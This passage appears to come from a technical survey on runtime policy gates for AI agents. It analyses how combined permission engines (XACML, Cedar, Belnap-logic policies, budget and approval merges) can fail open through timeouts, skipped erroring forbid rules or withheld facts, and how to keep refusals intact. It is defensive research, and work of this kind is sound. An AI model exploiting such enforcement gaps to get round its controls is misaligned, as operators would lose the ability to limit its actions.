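Waiting for a person also makes the assumption of a frozen request less reliable, because the price may rise or the supplier may lose its verification between the manager's approval and the order. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore compares the approval record with the current case just before execution. An agent may still have permission to use the purchasing tool when the decision about this particular purchase no longer holds. Zhu and colleagues offer a similar, optional safeguard. The server stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the relevant state with the draft request, recomputes it at execution, and refuses the action if the two hashes differ.

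A gate can also be less strict because an earlier gate allowed the action. Suppose the supplier engine skips its register check for any order that the access engine has allowed, because its author assumes that only trained buyers have that access. The supplier engine then denies the purchase if it runs first and allows it if it runs after the access engine. Each engine's author may assume that the other engine checks more thoroughly.

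*ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes a milder case in a runtime with six layers of guards. Under its medium strictness setting, the last layer, a check by a language model, runs only when the earlier layers returned something other than a pass. If they return a pass, a problem that only the model would recognise goes unexamined.

ElephantBroker tightens its checks after three warnings within five turns. If earlier verdicts can only make a gate stricter, the gate still denies everything it would have denied alone, so the sequence preserves refusals. But the outcome may depend on the order, because a gate that runs after a warning can deny an action it would have allowed before one.

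A program that stops on a deny and otherwise moves to the next gate treats a timeout as a pass. If the supplier register responds too slowly, the supplier engine returns nothing, and the purchase goes through because no gate refused it. Uchibeke prevents this by requiring an explicit allow before a call can run and treating an unavailable policy as a deny.

Side effects usually cause harm on later requests. Suppose an €8,000 order is within the spending limit but the supplier is unverified, so the order is denied whichever engine runs first. If the spending engine runs first and deducts the €8,000 when it allows the order, the budget stays reduced after the supplier engine's deny, and the next legitimate purchase may fail. If the supplier engine runs first, the budget stays intact. Shivakumar and colleagues avoid this problem with a monitor that reserves quota tentatively, charges it only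 if every check passes, and otherwise discards the reservation.

Even then, order matters in a list of permissions that an agent can use up. In an example from the same paper, an agent may delete objects A and B once each. The first entry in the list permits one deletion of B, the second permits one deletion of A, and each call uses the first entry that fits. Somebody then widens the first entry to cover either object. If the agent now deletes A first, it uses up the widened entry, and no remaining entry permits deleting B. The broader permission has blocked a legitimate task, and it also lets the agent delete A twice. A gate that rewrites the request breaks the equivalence more directly, because later gates check a different request.

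### What stopping at the first deny leaves out

When all the conditions hold, stopping at the first deny gives the right verdict but only one engine's reason. The purchasing agent learns that the supplier is unverified, finds a verified one and resubmits the order, and only then learns that an €8,000 order needs a manager's approval. If it had received both engines' verdicts, it could have asked for approval of the new order straight away.

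The first reason also affects what the agent does next. Zhu and colleagues attach a recommended response to each reason code, such as backing off after a rate limit or refreshing the list of available tools after a missing permission. An agent that has both problems but is told only about the rate limit will wait and try again before learning that it also lacks permission, so waiting could not have helped. *MetaPermit* returns the reason for a denial to the agent so that it can change its plan. The paper reran 70 attack cases with full feedback, with a generic refusal and with no message, and found that full feedback improved recovery.

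ElephantBroker keeps more of the reasons. One of its layers runs regardless of what the earlier layers returned, collects every constraint they triggered, and adds the whole set to the agent's instructions. Disclosing less can be safer, because an attacker may control what the agent reads and does. Zhu and colleagues want error messages to hide the names of privileged tools and fields. A system can still evaluate every gate and record every reason for its operators while giving the agent only the reasons it is allowed to see.

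### The telemetry paper's two operators

Pathak and Jain (2026) define both ways of combining policies in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Their system monitors records of what agents do and intervenes when a record violates a policy. Each policy returns an action (allow, flag, quarantine or deny) and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The sequential operator applies one policy and then the next, and stops if a policy returns deny. The parallel operator evaluates both policies and returns the stricter action and the higher of the two confidences. From strictest to least strict, the actions are deny, quarantine, flag and allow.

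Their determinism theorem shows that the parallel operator gives a unique result, regardless of the order of evaluation, if the actions form a finite set with a strict ranking and each policy is deterministic. The reason is the same as in Besanson's proof. In a separate theorem, they prove refusal preservation and, as Besanson does, that adding policies never weakens enforcement.

Both theorems are correct, but they rely on the paper's definition of a policy as a function of the event alone. Two deterministic policies that share a changing budget could still give different results in different orders. Order made no difference in any of the simulations, as must be the case if the code computes a maximum. The simulations are a more useful test of another theorem, which bounds the rate of false quarantines assuming that errors are independent. About 16% of 10,000 runs exceeded that bound, which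 Pathak and Jain attribute to correlated errors.

No theorem in the paper relates the two operators. Under the four conditions, they give the same answer when policies return only allow or deny. The definition of the sequential operator is too brief to show whether this holds for the intermediate actions, since it specifies only what a deny does. If the last policy's answer counts, a quarantine followed by an allow gives allow, while the reverse order gives quarantine. If the strictest action is carried forward instead, both orders give quarantine.

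Confidence scores are harder to reconcile. Suppose one policy denies with confidence 0.6 and another with 0.9. The parallel operator reports 0.9, but the sequential one stops at the first deny, so it reports 0.6 or 0.9 depending on which policy runs first. If one policy denies with confidence 0.5 and another allows with 0.95, the parallel operator returns a deny with confidence 0.95, which overstates the confidence of the denial. Taking the highest confidence among the policies that returned the strictest action would fix this and still be order-independent.

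The assumption of determinism is hard to meet when a language model does part of the judging. MetaPermit uses a model to describe each call and a fixed policy to decide on it. The paper reports that, of 50 authorisation queries repeated 20 times each, only 42% got the same verdict every time. Rerunning such a gate after an approval could turn a deny into an allow even though the request has not changed. A recorded deny should therefore stand until something relevant changes.

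Order independence also does not guarantee that a denial arrives in time. Pathak and Jain's system missed about 37 violations in a test on 12,000 recorded traces, and in roughly 15 of these, enforcement came within 2 milliseconds of the operation's completion. A policy engine that races the action is not a gate in the sense used here. The response to suspect information had a larger effect in their tests with forged records. The system detected 98.7% of forgeries in both modes, but 18.4% of the attacks succeeded when it failed open and 1.3% when it failed closed. Failing closed reduced availability by 8.2%.

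### What order is good for

*Orderly versus Disorderly Policies*, an essay from the makers of the general-purpose policy engine Open Policy Agent, compares policies in which the first applicable statement decides with policies that combine all applicable statements. It argues that ordered policies make overrides easy. Suppose a security flaw forces a company to block all access to its finance pages. With an ordered policy, the administrator can add one deny at the top without reading the rest. With an unordered policy where allow overrides deny, the administrator has to find and disable every allow that applies.

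That comparison depends on allow overriding deny. Under deny-overrides, the administrator can add the same statement anywhere and it blocks everything, so order gives no advantage for an emergency block. Order does make it easy to grant an emergency permission, because one allow at the top cancels every refusal below it, but refusal preservation is meant to prevent this.

The essay finds that unordered policies combine much better. If two teams have each written an ordered policy, somebody has to decide whose goes first, and that team wins every conflict. Two unordered policies can be pooled, with one rule for resolving conflicts. Ordered policies also become hard to read as they grow, because the effect of the thousandth statement depends on the 999 before it. The essay does not conclude that either kind is clearly better overall, and it recommends a language that supports both. For engines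 with separate owners, that suggests using order freely within each engine and an unordered merge between engines.

MetaPermit orders its checks for a different reason, which is that some questions presuppose others. Its model first assigns five values to a call, including whether the user's request is clear, whether the tool serves that request and whether the arguments fit it. For example, it makes little sense to ask whether a payment's recipient fits the request if the request is incomprehensible.

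Rule order affects MetaPermit's verdicts less than this suggests. The policy checks six deny rules, then two allow rules, and denies anything left over. Rearranging the six deny rules can change the feedback but never the verdict, because a call that matches any of them is denied. Moving an allow rule to the top can change the verdict, but only because the published rules omit conditions that earlier rules have already tested. For example, if the rule for low-risk calls came first, it would allow incomprehensible requests and irrelevant tools.

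If each allow rule states its conditions in full, the result no longer depends on the order of the rules. The five values can form 96 combinations, and the policy allows the same eight whatever order the rules are checked in. MetaPermit's order then serves to give the agent the most useful explanation first and to keep the rules short.

The remaining reason to care about order is speed. ElephantBroker runs fixed rules first and a language model last. Suppose two gates run in sequence, stopping at the first deny. Let c₁ and c₂ be their running times and p₁ and p₂ their probabilities of denying a request. Running gate 1 first takes c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ on average, and running gate 2 first takes c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. Gate 1 should therefore go first when c₁/p₁ is smaller than c₂/p₂, which favours gates that are fast and deny often. Under the four conditions, the order does not affect the verdict, so it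 can be chosen for speed alone.

The saving applies only to actions that some gate refuses. An allowed action has to pass every gate, so a sequence takes the sum of their times, while gates run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. If most of an agent's actions are allowed, running the gates in parallel will often give a faster answer, though it uses more computation on the refused ones.

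### Exceptions without order

Companies need exceptions. Suppose the unverified supplier is the only one with stock, and the company accepts the risk. In an ordered policy, somebody adds a rule at the top that allows purchases from this supplier. The purchase goes through because the new rule overrides the supplier engine's deny, but it also overrides the spending engine's escalation, although nobody meant to waive the spending limit.

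Alternatively, the exception can go inside the deny rule. The supplier engine's rule changes from "deny if the supplier is unverified" to "deny if the supplier is unverified and no valid exception covers the order". A valid exception might name the supplier, set a maximum amount and expire after a week. When the engine finds one, it allows the order, so the merge has no refusal to override. The spending engine still escalates, so the combined verdict is escalate, whatever sequence the engines run in.

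This moves the decision to the owner of the deny rule, who must agree to the new condition and to who can grant exceptions under it. If three engines deny an action, three owners must agree. That is slower than adding a line at the top of a list, but each owner gives up only their own objection. Similarly, ElephantBroker accepts approvals only from a supervisor with enough authority over the violated rule. Some of its rules allow no exceptions. In one example, a ban on releasing software during a freeze holds no matter how many supervisors approve the release.

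An owner can also require two people to agree. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adopts such a control from NIST, the US standards agency, to reduce the risk from insiders. NIST warns organisations to consider the danger of waiting for two approvals when public safety requires an immediate response.

Emergencies are the hardest case, since the rule's owner may be unreachable. The usual answer is a "break-glass" procedure, which gives people emergency access they do not normally have. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues against accounts that hold such access permanently, because an attacker who takes one over gets the access too. It proposes emergency accounts that start with no permissions and can only request temporary ones, with approval from several people, immediate alerts and full logging. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) takes a similar approach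 to emergency access to health records. When a patient's explicit consent is unavailable, the system combines the requester's identity, the patient's claimed identity, evidence of the emergency and the scope of disclosure into one request, which a separate authority decides.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) does not let agents use the emergency route. A certified human operator signs the override, a separate emergency policy has to permit it, and the system records it permanently. The paper argues that its security theorem still holds because agents cannot obtain the emergency credentials. This is right for actions that agents start on their own authority, but in the system as a whole the emergency policy is an allow that can override a deny. The same thing happens in Bonatti and colleagues' hospital, where a union higher up could override the trials office's refusal. The emergency policy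 needs the same remedy, a strict limit on which actions it can cover.

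## Theory: abstentions, errors and default answers

An engine cannot always return allow or deny. Its rules may not cover the action, so it abstains. It may fail, for example because the supplier register does not respond. Or it may run normally but lack a fact that its rules need, such as whether anybody has verified the supplier. The system must still either run the action or block it, so it has a default answer for each of these cases, even if nobody chose it deliberately. A bad default can block harmless actions or allow ones that should have been refused, whatever order the engines run in.

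### Where the default applies

Suppose the agent orders €4,000 of goods from a verified supplier. The access, spending and supplier engines allow the order, and the data-protection engine abstains. The company's default is deny, because it wants to refuse any action that no engine has allowed. If each engine applies this default itself, the data-protection engine's abstention becomes a deny, and deny-overrides blocks the order even though no policy prohibits it. If the system merges the verdicts first and applies the default only when every engine has abstained, the order goes through.

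In *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, Bruns and Huth illustrate the same problem with a city that wants to combine the policies of its two libraries. One library lets the public use its coatroom. The other has no coatroom, so its policy has no rule about one. If the second library adds a default deny before the merge, the merged policy bars the public from the first library's coatroom. Applying the default after the merge keeps the coatroom open.

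If each department merges its own engines' verdicts and applies a default of deny before reporting, a department whose engines all abstain reports a deny that overrides the other departments' verdicts. The default should therefore apply once, at the top level.

Reading each abstention as an allow would also let the €4,000 order through, but it removes a safeguard. Suppose the company gives the agent a new tool that cancels supply contracts. None of the four engines has a rule for it yet, so all four abstain. Denying by default after the merge blocks the cancellation. If the system reads each abstention as an allow, it merges four allows and the agent cancels the contract, although nobody decided that it could.

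A default applied after the merge also has a weakness. Suppose the data-protection team extends its engine to the new tool and has it return allow whenever no personal data is involved. In those cases one engine allows and three abstain, so the merged verdict is allow, even though the owner of the access engine has still not granted the tool to the agent. The data-protection engine's allow means only that it has no objection, but the merge treats it like the access engine's allow, which grants a permission. The company can have engines like the data-protection engine abstain when they have no objection, or it can require an explicit allow from the access engine. With either change, the result still does not depend on order.

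The example also shows a limit of Besanson's result that adding a gate never makes the outcome more permissive, since his gates never abstain. If engines can abstain and a default applies when none of them decides, a new engine's allow can replace a default deny, but it cannot replace a deny that another engine returned.

### Four values and two orderings

Bruns and Huth (journal version, 2011) based their policy language PBel on the philosopher Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic. For each request, a PBel policy returns allow, deny, *neither* (a gap) or *both* (a conflict).

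Two orderings rank these values. In the truth ordering, a higher value is more permissive, so deny is at the bottom and allow at the top. *Neither* and *both* lie between them and are not comparable with each other. In the information ordering, a higher value contains more information. *Neither* is at the bottom because it contains none, and *both* is at the top because it contains an allow and a deny. Allow and deny lie between them.

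The join in the information ordering pools what two policies returned:

| Merged with | neither | allow | deny | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **neither** | neither | allow | deny | both |
| **allow** | allow | allow | both | both |
| **deny** | deny | both | deny | both |
| **both** | both | both | both | both |

This merge is a join, so the order of the policies cannot affect its result. An allow and a deny give *both*, which records the refusal but does not by itself make the result a deny. A later step decides how to treat *both*. Turning it into deny gives deny-overrides, and turning it into allow gives permit-overrides. Turning it into escalate would let a manager approve something that an engine refused. How to treat *neither* is a separate choice, and it is the default from the library example.

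PBel can also merge two policies by taking the lower value in the truth ordering. Merging allow with *neither* then gives *neither*, which a default of deny turns into a refusal. Under this merge, the action runs only if every policy allows it, and applying the default before or after the merge makes no difference. The library problem arises only when one policy's allow can fill another's gap. A designer has to choose between the two readings, because adding an allow and adding an abstention cannot both leave every other verdict unchanged. If they did, merging allow with abstain would have to give both verdicts at once.

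Bruns and Huth show that PBel can express every way of combining a fixed number of four-valued answers. These include majority voting and first-applicable, a priority operator that consults the second policy only if the first returns *neither*. Writing a policy in PBel therefore does not guarantee order independence or refusal preservation. Restricted versions of the language have grammars that rule out gaps, conflicts or both, so a designer can ensure that the enforcement point never receives an answer it cannot act on.

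*Neither* describes an abstention well, but not a failure. The data-protection engine abstains when it has checked the order and found no rule that applies. If the supplier engine times out, nobody knows whether it would have denied the order. Recording the timeout as *neither* lets the access engine's allow become the combined result, just as if the timeout were treated as a pass.

### What a failed rule could have returned

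Besides Permit and Deny, XACML 3.0 has separate decisions for abstentions (NotApplicable) and errors (Indeterminate). While combining rules and policies, the decision point also tracks what an Indeterminate could have been without the error. OASIS defines Indeterminate{D} as one that could have been a Deny but not a Permit, Indeterminate{P} as one that could have been a Permit but not a Deny, and Indeterminate{DP} as one that could have been either.

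Suppose one rule permits the €4,000 order and another denies any order from an unverified supplier. The supplier register times out, so the decision point cannot evaluate the second rule's condition. That rule can only ever deny, so its value is Indeterminate{D}. Deny-overrides then works through its cases:

1. No rule returned Deny, so the result is not Deny.
2. No rule returned Indeterminate{DP}, so the second case does not apply either.
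3. One rule returned Indeterminate{D} and another returned Permit, so the result is Indeterminate{DP}.

This result matches the information available to the decision point. If the supplier is verified, the deny rule does not apply and the order is permitted, and if the supplier is unverified, the answer is Deny. Now suppose the register works and the supplier is verified, but a second permit rule fails because it cannot load a list of framework contracts. Its value is Indeterminate{P}, and merging that with the first rule's Permit gives Permit. The failed rule could only have added another permission, so its failure does not affect the decision.

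With these values, deny-overrides is still a join. NotApplicable ranks lowest and Deny highest, with Indeterminate{DP} just below Deny. Two separate branches lead from NotApplicable up to Indeterminate{DP}. One contains Indeterminate{P} and, above it, Permit, and the other contains only Indeterminate{D}. Permit and Indeterminate{D} are not comparable, and their join is Indeterminate{DP}, which is stricter than both. Besanson allowed for joins that produce a third value in this way but did not use them. Because deny-overrides is a join, the combined decision does not depend on the order of the policies, and it is Deny whenever any policy returns Deny.

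The older version of deny-overrides for combining whole policies turned any Indeterminate into a Deny. A policy that contained only permit rules could therefore block an order by failing, even if another policy permitted it. On the OASIS committee's mailing list, one member argued that a policy could track whether all its rules had the same effect and pass this up with the error. According to a later message on the list, the committee dropped the old treatment as an unnecessary "anomaly" because permit-overrides had no matching rule. The standard defines all this in English and pseudo-code. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson wrote a formal semantics for it because they thought the English was easy to misinterpret.

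The decision point drops the letters from its final answer, so the enforcement point receives a plain Indeterminate. Whether the order runs then depends on how the enforcement point treats an answer other than Permit or Deny. OASIS offers two rules that always return one or the other. *Deny-unless-permit* returns Permit if anything below it did, and otherwise Deny. Wrapped around a single policy set that uses deny-overrides, it turns the Indeterminate into a Deny. Applied directly to several engines, however, it would let one Permit override every Deny. *Permit-unless-deny* returns Deny if anything below it did, and otherwise Permit. It keeps every Deny that an engine returns, but it would allow the order while the register is down, because the timeout prevented an engine from returning its Deny.

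### Failing closed and asking for evidence

*Faramesh* denies or defers an action after any failure, including a missing policy, unavailable context or a fault in the system itself. "Defer" is its term for escalate. In the paper's own test with timeouts and a kill switch, all 200 actions were denied or deferred. Deferral is the weaker safeguard, because it is safe only if a manager's approval cannot replace the supplier engine's missing verdict.

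The paper's "coverage" figure is harder to interpret. The paper defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid authorisation, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, this means about seven attempts in 10,000 ran without one. The paper attributes the gap to injected faults and malformed requests, but the system should fail closed in those cases, and the paper also reports that every listed type of bypass attempt failed.

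*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that sends an action to a person when facts are missing. Its rules can require a particular type of evidence, such as an approved change ticket, which no number of other documents can replace. The system denies an action if any matching rule denies it. Otherwise, it sends the action to review if a matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing or if no rule matches. It allows all other actions. The system therefore escalates unknown actions by default, so it would refer a call to the new contract-cancelling tool to a manager.

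They state two propositions about this rule. *Deny dominance* means that once a matching rule denies an action, adding allow or review rules cannot make the decision more permissive. This is refusal preservation, and it follows from checking for denies first. *Evidence monotonicity* covers actions that no deny rule matches. If required evidence disappears, expires or loses its signature, an allow becomes a review unless an equivalent item meets the requirement.

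Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude from this that removing evidence cannot create a new allow. That holds for evidence in the supplier's favour but is doubtful for evidence against the supplier. Their system rejects items that fail a contradiction check. Suppose the agent submits a certificate showing that the supplier is registered and a later notice that the registration has been withdrawn. The notice contradicts the certificate, so the system rejects the certificate and sends the order to review. If the agent leaves out the notice, nothing contradicts the certificate, and the system may allow the order. The proposition would need a further condition, either that accepting one item never depends on the absence of another or that the agent does not choose what to submit.

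Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the system on 60,000 synthetic cases, and it wrongly allowed none. It wrongly allowed 29% of all cases without the evidence requirement, 21% without deny precedence, and 13% without the review of unknown actions. The reference answers came from a policy with the same rules about evidence and review, so these figures measure each rule's effect in this benchmark but provide little evidence about real organisations.

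In a smaller test, two people independently judged 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on every one, including 80 that they would allow. *VeriWeave Govern* wrongly allowed none of the 150 but sent 30 of those 80 to review. Two general policy engines, using translated versions of the study's rules, had the same numbers of errors. The developers had themselves labelled the 30 cases as needing review, so the extra reviews came from cautious policies and could be reduced without changing how the system merges verdicts.

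### Cedar skips a policy that errors

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in which each policy either permits or forbids. According to its guide, the decision is Deny if any forbid policy evaluates to true. Otherwise it is Allow if any permit policy evaluates to true, and Deny if none does. This is deny-overrides with a default of deny applied after the merge. Cedar skips any policy whose evaluation produces an error and lists it in the diagnostics returned with the decision.

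Other official documents confirm the rule. Cedar's security page warns developers that a policy with an error plays no part in the decision, and its validation page says such policies have no impact. Cedar's core library handles errors only by skipping the policy, and a comment in the source code says the decision will be "as if the erroring policy did not exist".

Skipping a policy that produces an error is safe for a permit policy, because it can only remove a permission, but skipping a forbid policy can remove a prohibition. Suppose one policy permits buyers to create orders, and another forbids an order if the supplier's "verified" attribute is false. Nobody has filled in that attribute for a new supplier, so reading it produces an error. Cedar skips the forbid policy, the permit policy applies, and the decision is Allow. Since no Cedar policy can affect the evaluation of another, the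 result is the same in every order. Cedar's developers have proved that a forbid policy that evaluates to true always leads to Deny, but the proof does not cover this case because the forbid policy produced an error.

The table compares this with the other error rules. In both columns, one check fails and another allows the action.

| Error rule | The failed check could only deny | The failed check could only allow |
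|---|---|---|
| XACML 3.0, deny-overrides | indeterminate | allow |
| Older XACML, deny-overrides between policies | deny | deny |
| *Faramesh* | deny or escalate | deny or escalate |
| Cedar | allow | allow |

Order can matter inside a single Cedar policy because Cedar short-circuits, skipping parts of an expression that it does not need, according to the personal blog One Cloud Please. Suppose a forbid policy applies if the supplier is unverified *or* on a blocklist. If a blocklisted supplier has no "verified" attribute, Cedar looks for that attribute first, hits an error and skips the whole policy. If the blocklist check came first, it would be true, so Cedar would stop there and deny the request. Writing two separate forbid policies avoids the problem, because an error in one does not affect the other.

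Cedar's designers decided against denying every request for which some policy produces an error, because an application that works with 100 policies might start refusing everything when somebody adds a faulty 101st. Developers who want stricter behaviour can have the application read the diagnostics and change the decision itself, which One Cloud Please also suggests.

The concern is reasonable, especially where several teams share a policy store, but the application can address it without ignoring failed forbid policies. It could overturn an Allow only when the diagnostics report an error in a forbid policy, much as XACML 3.0 does with Indeterminate{D}. A faulty permit policy would then block nothing. A faulty forbid policy could block only requests within its scope (the users, actions and resources it names), because Cedar evaluates the scope first and that step cannot produce an error.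 A faulty forbid policy that covers every user, action and resource could still stop the whole application.

A policy writer can also put a limit in a permit policy, so that an error does not remove the limit. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to controlling agents' tool calls, gives a permit policy that lets a user called John process refunds of less than $500. If the amount is missing, the policy fails and Cedar denies the refund by default. If one policy instead permitted all of John's refunds and another forbade those of $500 or more, a missing amount would disable the limit. However, a limit placed in permit policies must be repeated in each one, whereas a single forbid policy covers them all.

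Cedar's developers recommend checking policies against a *schema*, which describes the attributes of each kind of entity. The validator detects misspelt attributes, comparisons between the wrong types, and optional attributes that a policy reads without first checking that they exist. A policy that passes produces no such errors at run time, as long as the requests and data also follow the schema.

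Validation removes the error but does not always restore the refusal. A policy writer can fix the forbid policy by writing "forbid if the attribute exists and is false", but a supplier without the attribute still gets through, and the diagnostics no longer contain an error. The fix on One Cloud Please for a similar policy about network access uses the safer form "forbid unless the attribute exists and is true". The validator accepts both versions because they test for the attribute before reading it, but only the second denies the order when the attribute is missing.

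### When hiding a fact helps the requester

Missing facts are more dangerous if the agent, or an attacker who has misled it, can choose which facts to supply. XACML's default setting has the same weakness as the first repair. Each place where a policy reads an attribute has a setting called MustBePresent, which is false by default. When it is false, a missing attribute produces an empty collection of values, so a test for "unverified" in that collection is false. If the deny rule applies only when this test is true, it returns NotApplicable and the other rule's Permit stands. If MustBePresent is set to true, the deny rule returns Indeterminate{D} and the combined result is Indeterminate{DP}, as in the earlier example.

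To prevent this, withholding facts must never turn another answer into an allow. Jason Crampton and Charles Morisset treat this requirement as a form of monotonicity in their work on attribute-based access control. It concerns adding or removing facts, whereas the monotonicity results of Tschantz and Krishnamurthi and of Besanson concern adding policies.

For a strictest-verdict merge that ignores abstentions and then defaults to deny, the requirement holds if every engine meets three conditions when somebody withholds a fact:

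- A deny stays a deny.
- An escalate stays an escalate or becomes a deny.
- An abstain does not become an allow.

The proof has three cases. If the merged verdict on the full facts was not allow, then some engine denied, some engine escalated, or every engine abstained. In the first case, the deny remains. In the second, the engine that escalated still escalates or denies. In the third, no engine has started to allow, so the result is either the default deny or a verdict from some engine that is at least as strict as escalate. An engine's allow may change to any verdict, including an abstention, without creating a new allow.

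The supplier engine violates the first condition if it denies suppliers marked as unverified and abstains when the mark is missing. It meets all three conditions if it denies every order unless the facts show that the supplier is verified. Likewise, a rule that denies suppliers on a sanctions list has to become one that denies an order unless somebody has confirmed that the supplier is not on the list. The new rule refuses legitimate suppliers until that check is done.

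An engine can avoid part of this problem by looking up the facts itself. In XACML, a component called the context handler can fetch attributes from other sources, so the supplier's status can come from the register and the agent cannot leave it out. The standard also requires the decision point to behave as if each attribute's values were complete before the first test and fixed from then on. Otherwise, a status that arrived during evaluation would be missing for one rule and present for the next, and the verdict could depend on the order of the rules.

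## Theory: verdicts that carry limits, duties and approvals

So far each verdict has been a single word, but agent policies often allow an action only on certain conditions. A finance policy might allow an order provided that it costs no more than €6,000, a manager approves it and somebody tells the budget holder. A system has to merge these conditions as well. If it merges only the words and keeps the conditions from whichever engine responded first, the outcome can depend on the engines' order even when both return allow.

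### Merging each part by its own rule

The usual solution is to split every policy into parts and give each part its own merge rule. Suppose the purchasing and finance departments each write a policy for the purchasing agent.

| Part | Purchasing policy | Finance policy | Merge rule | Merged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | supplier search, order form, email | supplier search, order form, invoice archive | keep what both permit | supplier search, order form |
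| Data | price lists, order history, supplier contacts | price lists, order history, invoices | keep what both permit | price lists, order history |
| Limit per order | €10,000 | €6,000 | take the smaller | €6,000 |
| Approval | not required | required | require it if either does | required |
| Obligations | log the order | log the order, notify the budget holder | collect all | log the order, notify the budget holder |

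Under the merged policy, the agent can place a €4,000 order once a manager approves it, and the system logs the order and notifies the budget holder. An €8,000 order fails because it exceeds the limit, although the purchasing policy alone would have allowed it. The agent also loses access to email and the invoice archive, because only one department permitted each.

Intersection, minimum, "if either does" and union all obey the three laws. Each part of a policy is merged separately, so the merge of whole policies obeys them too. This merge is also a join, in a ranking where one policy is at least as strict as another only if it is at least as strict on every part. Here, finance sets the lower limit but permits the invoice archive, so neither department's policy is stricter than the other, but the merged policy is stricter than both.

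If an engine has no rule about part of the verdict, the system has to fill in a value that changes nothing, such as all tools, no limit or no obligations. Treating a missing list of tools as an empty list would leave the agent with no tools.

Splitting a policy into parts can also lose information. Suppose a policy lets the agent email price lists and read supplier contacts, but forbids emailing the contacts. If the policy is written as one list of tools and one list of data, it permits both tools on both kinds of data, including emailing the contacts. The merge still works correctly, but the policy it receives is already too loose. The policy's writer can avoid this by listing the permitted pairs of tool and data, because sets of pairs can also be intersected.

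### The seven-part policy state

Tripathi and colleagues formalise part-by-part merging as an algebra. They write a policy state as ϖ = (p, T, Θ, B, Q, h, E) and define the composition ϖ₁ ⊗ ϖ₂ one part at a time.

| Part | Meaning | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| p | security profile: low, medium, high or very high | p₁ ⊔ p₂, the stricter profile |
| T | tools and services the agent may use | T₁ ∩ T₂ |
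| Θ | memory and data the agent may use | Θ₁ ∩ Θ₂ |
| B | remaining budget | min(B₁, B₂) |
| Q | rule on when the agent must save a usable result before it spends more | Q₁ ⊔ Q₂, the stricter rule |
| h | whether a person must approve (1 or 0) | h₁ ∨ h₂, which is 1 if either is |
| E | evidence the system must record | E₁ ∪ E₂ |

A higher profile brings more checks and never more access. One state is at least as restrictive as another if it is so on all seven parts. Two theorems describe the composition:

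- *Trust preservation*: the composed state is at least as restrictive as each of the two inputs. Composing policies therefore cannot add a tool, raise a budget, remove an approval or drop a record.
- *Least restrictive composition*: any other state that is at least as restrictive as both inputs is also at least as restrictive as the composed one. The composition therefore adds no restriction that neither policy called for.

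The proofs treat each part of a verdict separately. For example, a set of tools contained in both T₁ and T₂ is also contained in T₁ ∩ T₂, and a budget that exceeds neither B₁ nor B₂ does not exceed the smaller of the two. Trust preservation alone is a weak guarantee because a merge that banned everything would satisfy it. The second theorem rules out such a merge, and the two theorems together mean that ⊗ is the join.

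Both theorems are about policy states as somebody wrote them, so they cannot repair the email policy above. They also assume that the facts are right. Tripathi and colleagues make this explicit with a bound:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

The algebra addresses only the last term. If somebody has labelled a confidential contract as public, the agent can send it to a competitor and every theorem still holds. A third theorem, on the gate itself, adds little, because it shows that the gate admits exactly those actions that meet every encoded condition and stay under a risk ceiling, which is how the paper defines admissible actions.

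The minimum is the right rule for one agent under two budgets, but it fails when several agents draw on one budget. Suppose an agent with €6,000 left hands work to three sub-agents at once, each with its own cap of €6,000. The minimum gives each €6,000, so together they can spend €18,000. For such calls, Tripathi and colleagues also require that the amounts reserved for the sub-agents, plus whatever the parent keeps, not exceed the parent's remaining budget. The system must make each reservation in one indivisible step so that two sub-agents cannot claim the same money.

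### Policies that edit requests and responses

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* covers policies that also change what passes between the agent and a data source. It merges them into a *policy plan* with three parts: a gate result (deny, defer (escalate) or permit), an edited request, and instructions for trimming the response. In the paper's example, the data owner's policy permits a listing and keeps one group of fields. The agent's policy adds a filter for the agent's team, caps the listing at 100 records and keeps its own group of fields. The merged plan applies the team filter on top of the original query, uses the smaller of the two caps and returns only the fields that both policies keep.

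The paper's first proposition, *permutation invariance*, concerns the rules that match a given call. If the call, the policies and the available kinds of edit are fixed, those rules determine a single plan, whatever order they come in. The proposition rests on five conditions:

- **O1, identity and coverage.** The platform supplies the agent's identity, so the agent cannot choose it, and every request and response passes through the boundary.
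- **O2, fixed inputs.** The policies, the schema, the credential and the trusted facts do not change during the comparison. The boundary denies any call that no owner rule permits.
- **O3, stable meaning of each step.** Adding a filter really narrows the query, the cap applies after the fetch, row filters run before the boundary removes fields, and text masks run in a standard sequence.
- **O4, safe edits to writes.** The boundary may drop a field from an update only if the backend then leaves the stored value alone, and it may lower or raise a number only in the direction that the schema declares restrictive.
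- **O5, trusted state and held calls.** The facts stay fixed while the boundary computes the plan, and a held call sends nothing. If two rules disagree about how to hold a call, the system needs one defined interpretation or must block the call. An approval covers only the exact call that the approver saw.

Order independence depends mainly on O2, O3 and O5, while O4 matters mainly for a second proposition, that adding a restriction never enlarges the plan. O3 is easy to violate by accident. Suppose the agent asks for orders that are "open or urgent", and the boundary appends "and team = Lisbon" to the text of the query. Most query languages apply "and" before "or", so the result contains open orders from every team. The filter has to apply to the whole query, and the paper requires a connector to deny the call if it cannot guarantee this.

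The second proposition applies only after an owner rule has permitted the call, because the first permit replaces a default deny. It also excludes masks on free text, which according to the paper do not form a lattice. The system runs these masks in a fixed order, sorted by a key set in the schema, except that a rule that blanks a whole field replaces any partial mask. The text that a mask inserts must not trigger a later mask.

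Masks need this treatment because the order in which they run can change what stays visible. For example, one rule may hide all but the last four digits of a 16-digit card number, while another hides every run of six or more digits. If the card rule runs first, the last four digits stay visible because they are too few for the other rule to match. If the other rule runs first, it hides all sixteen. Fixing the order makes the result repeatable, but adding a mask can still reveal text. If a policy contains only the other rule, adding the card rule ahead of it exposes four digits that used to be hidden. By contrast, adding a set to an intersection can never make the intersection larger.

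### Merging the policies of a chain of tools

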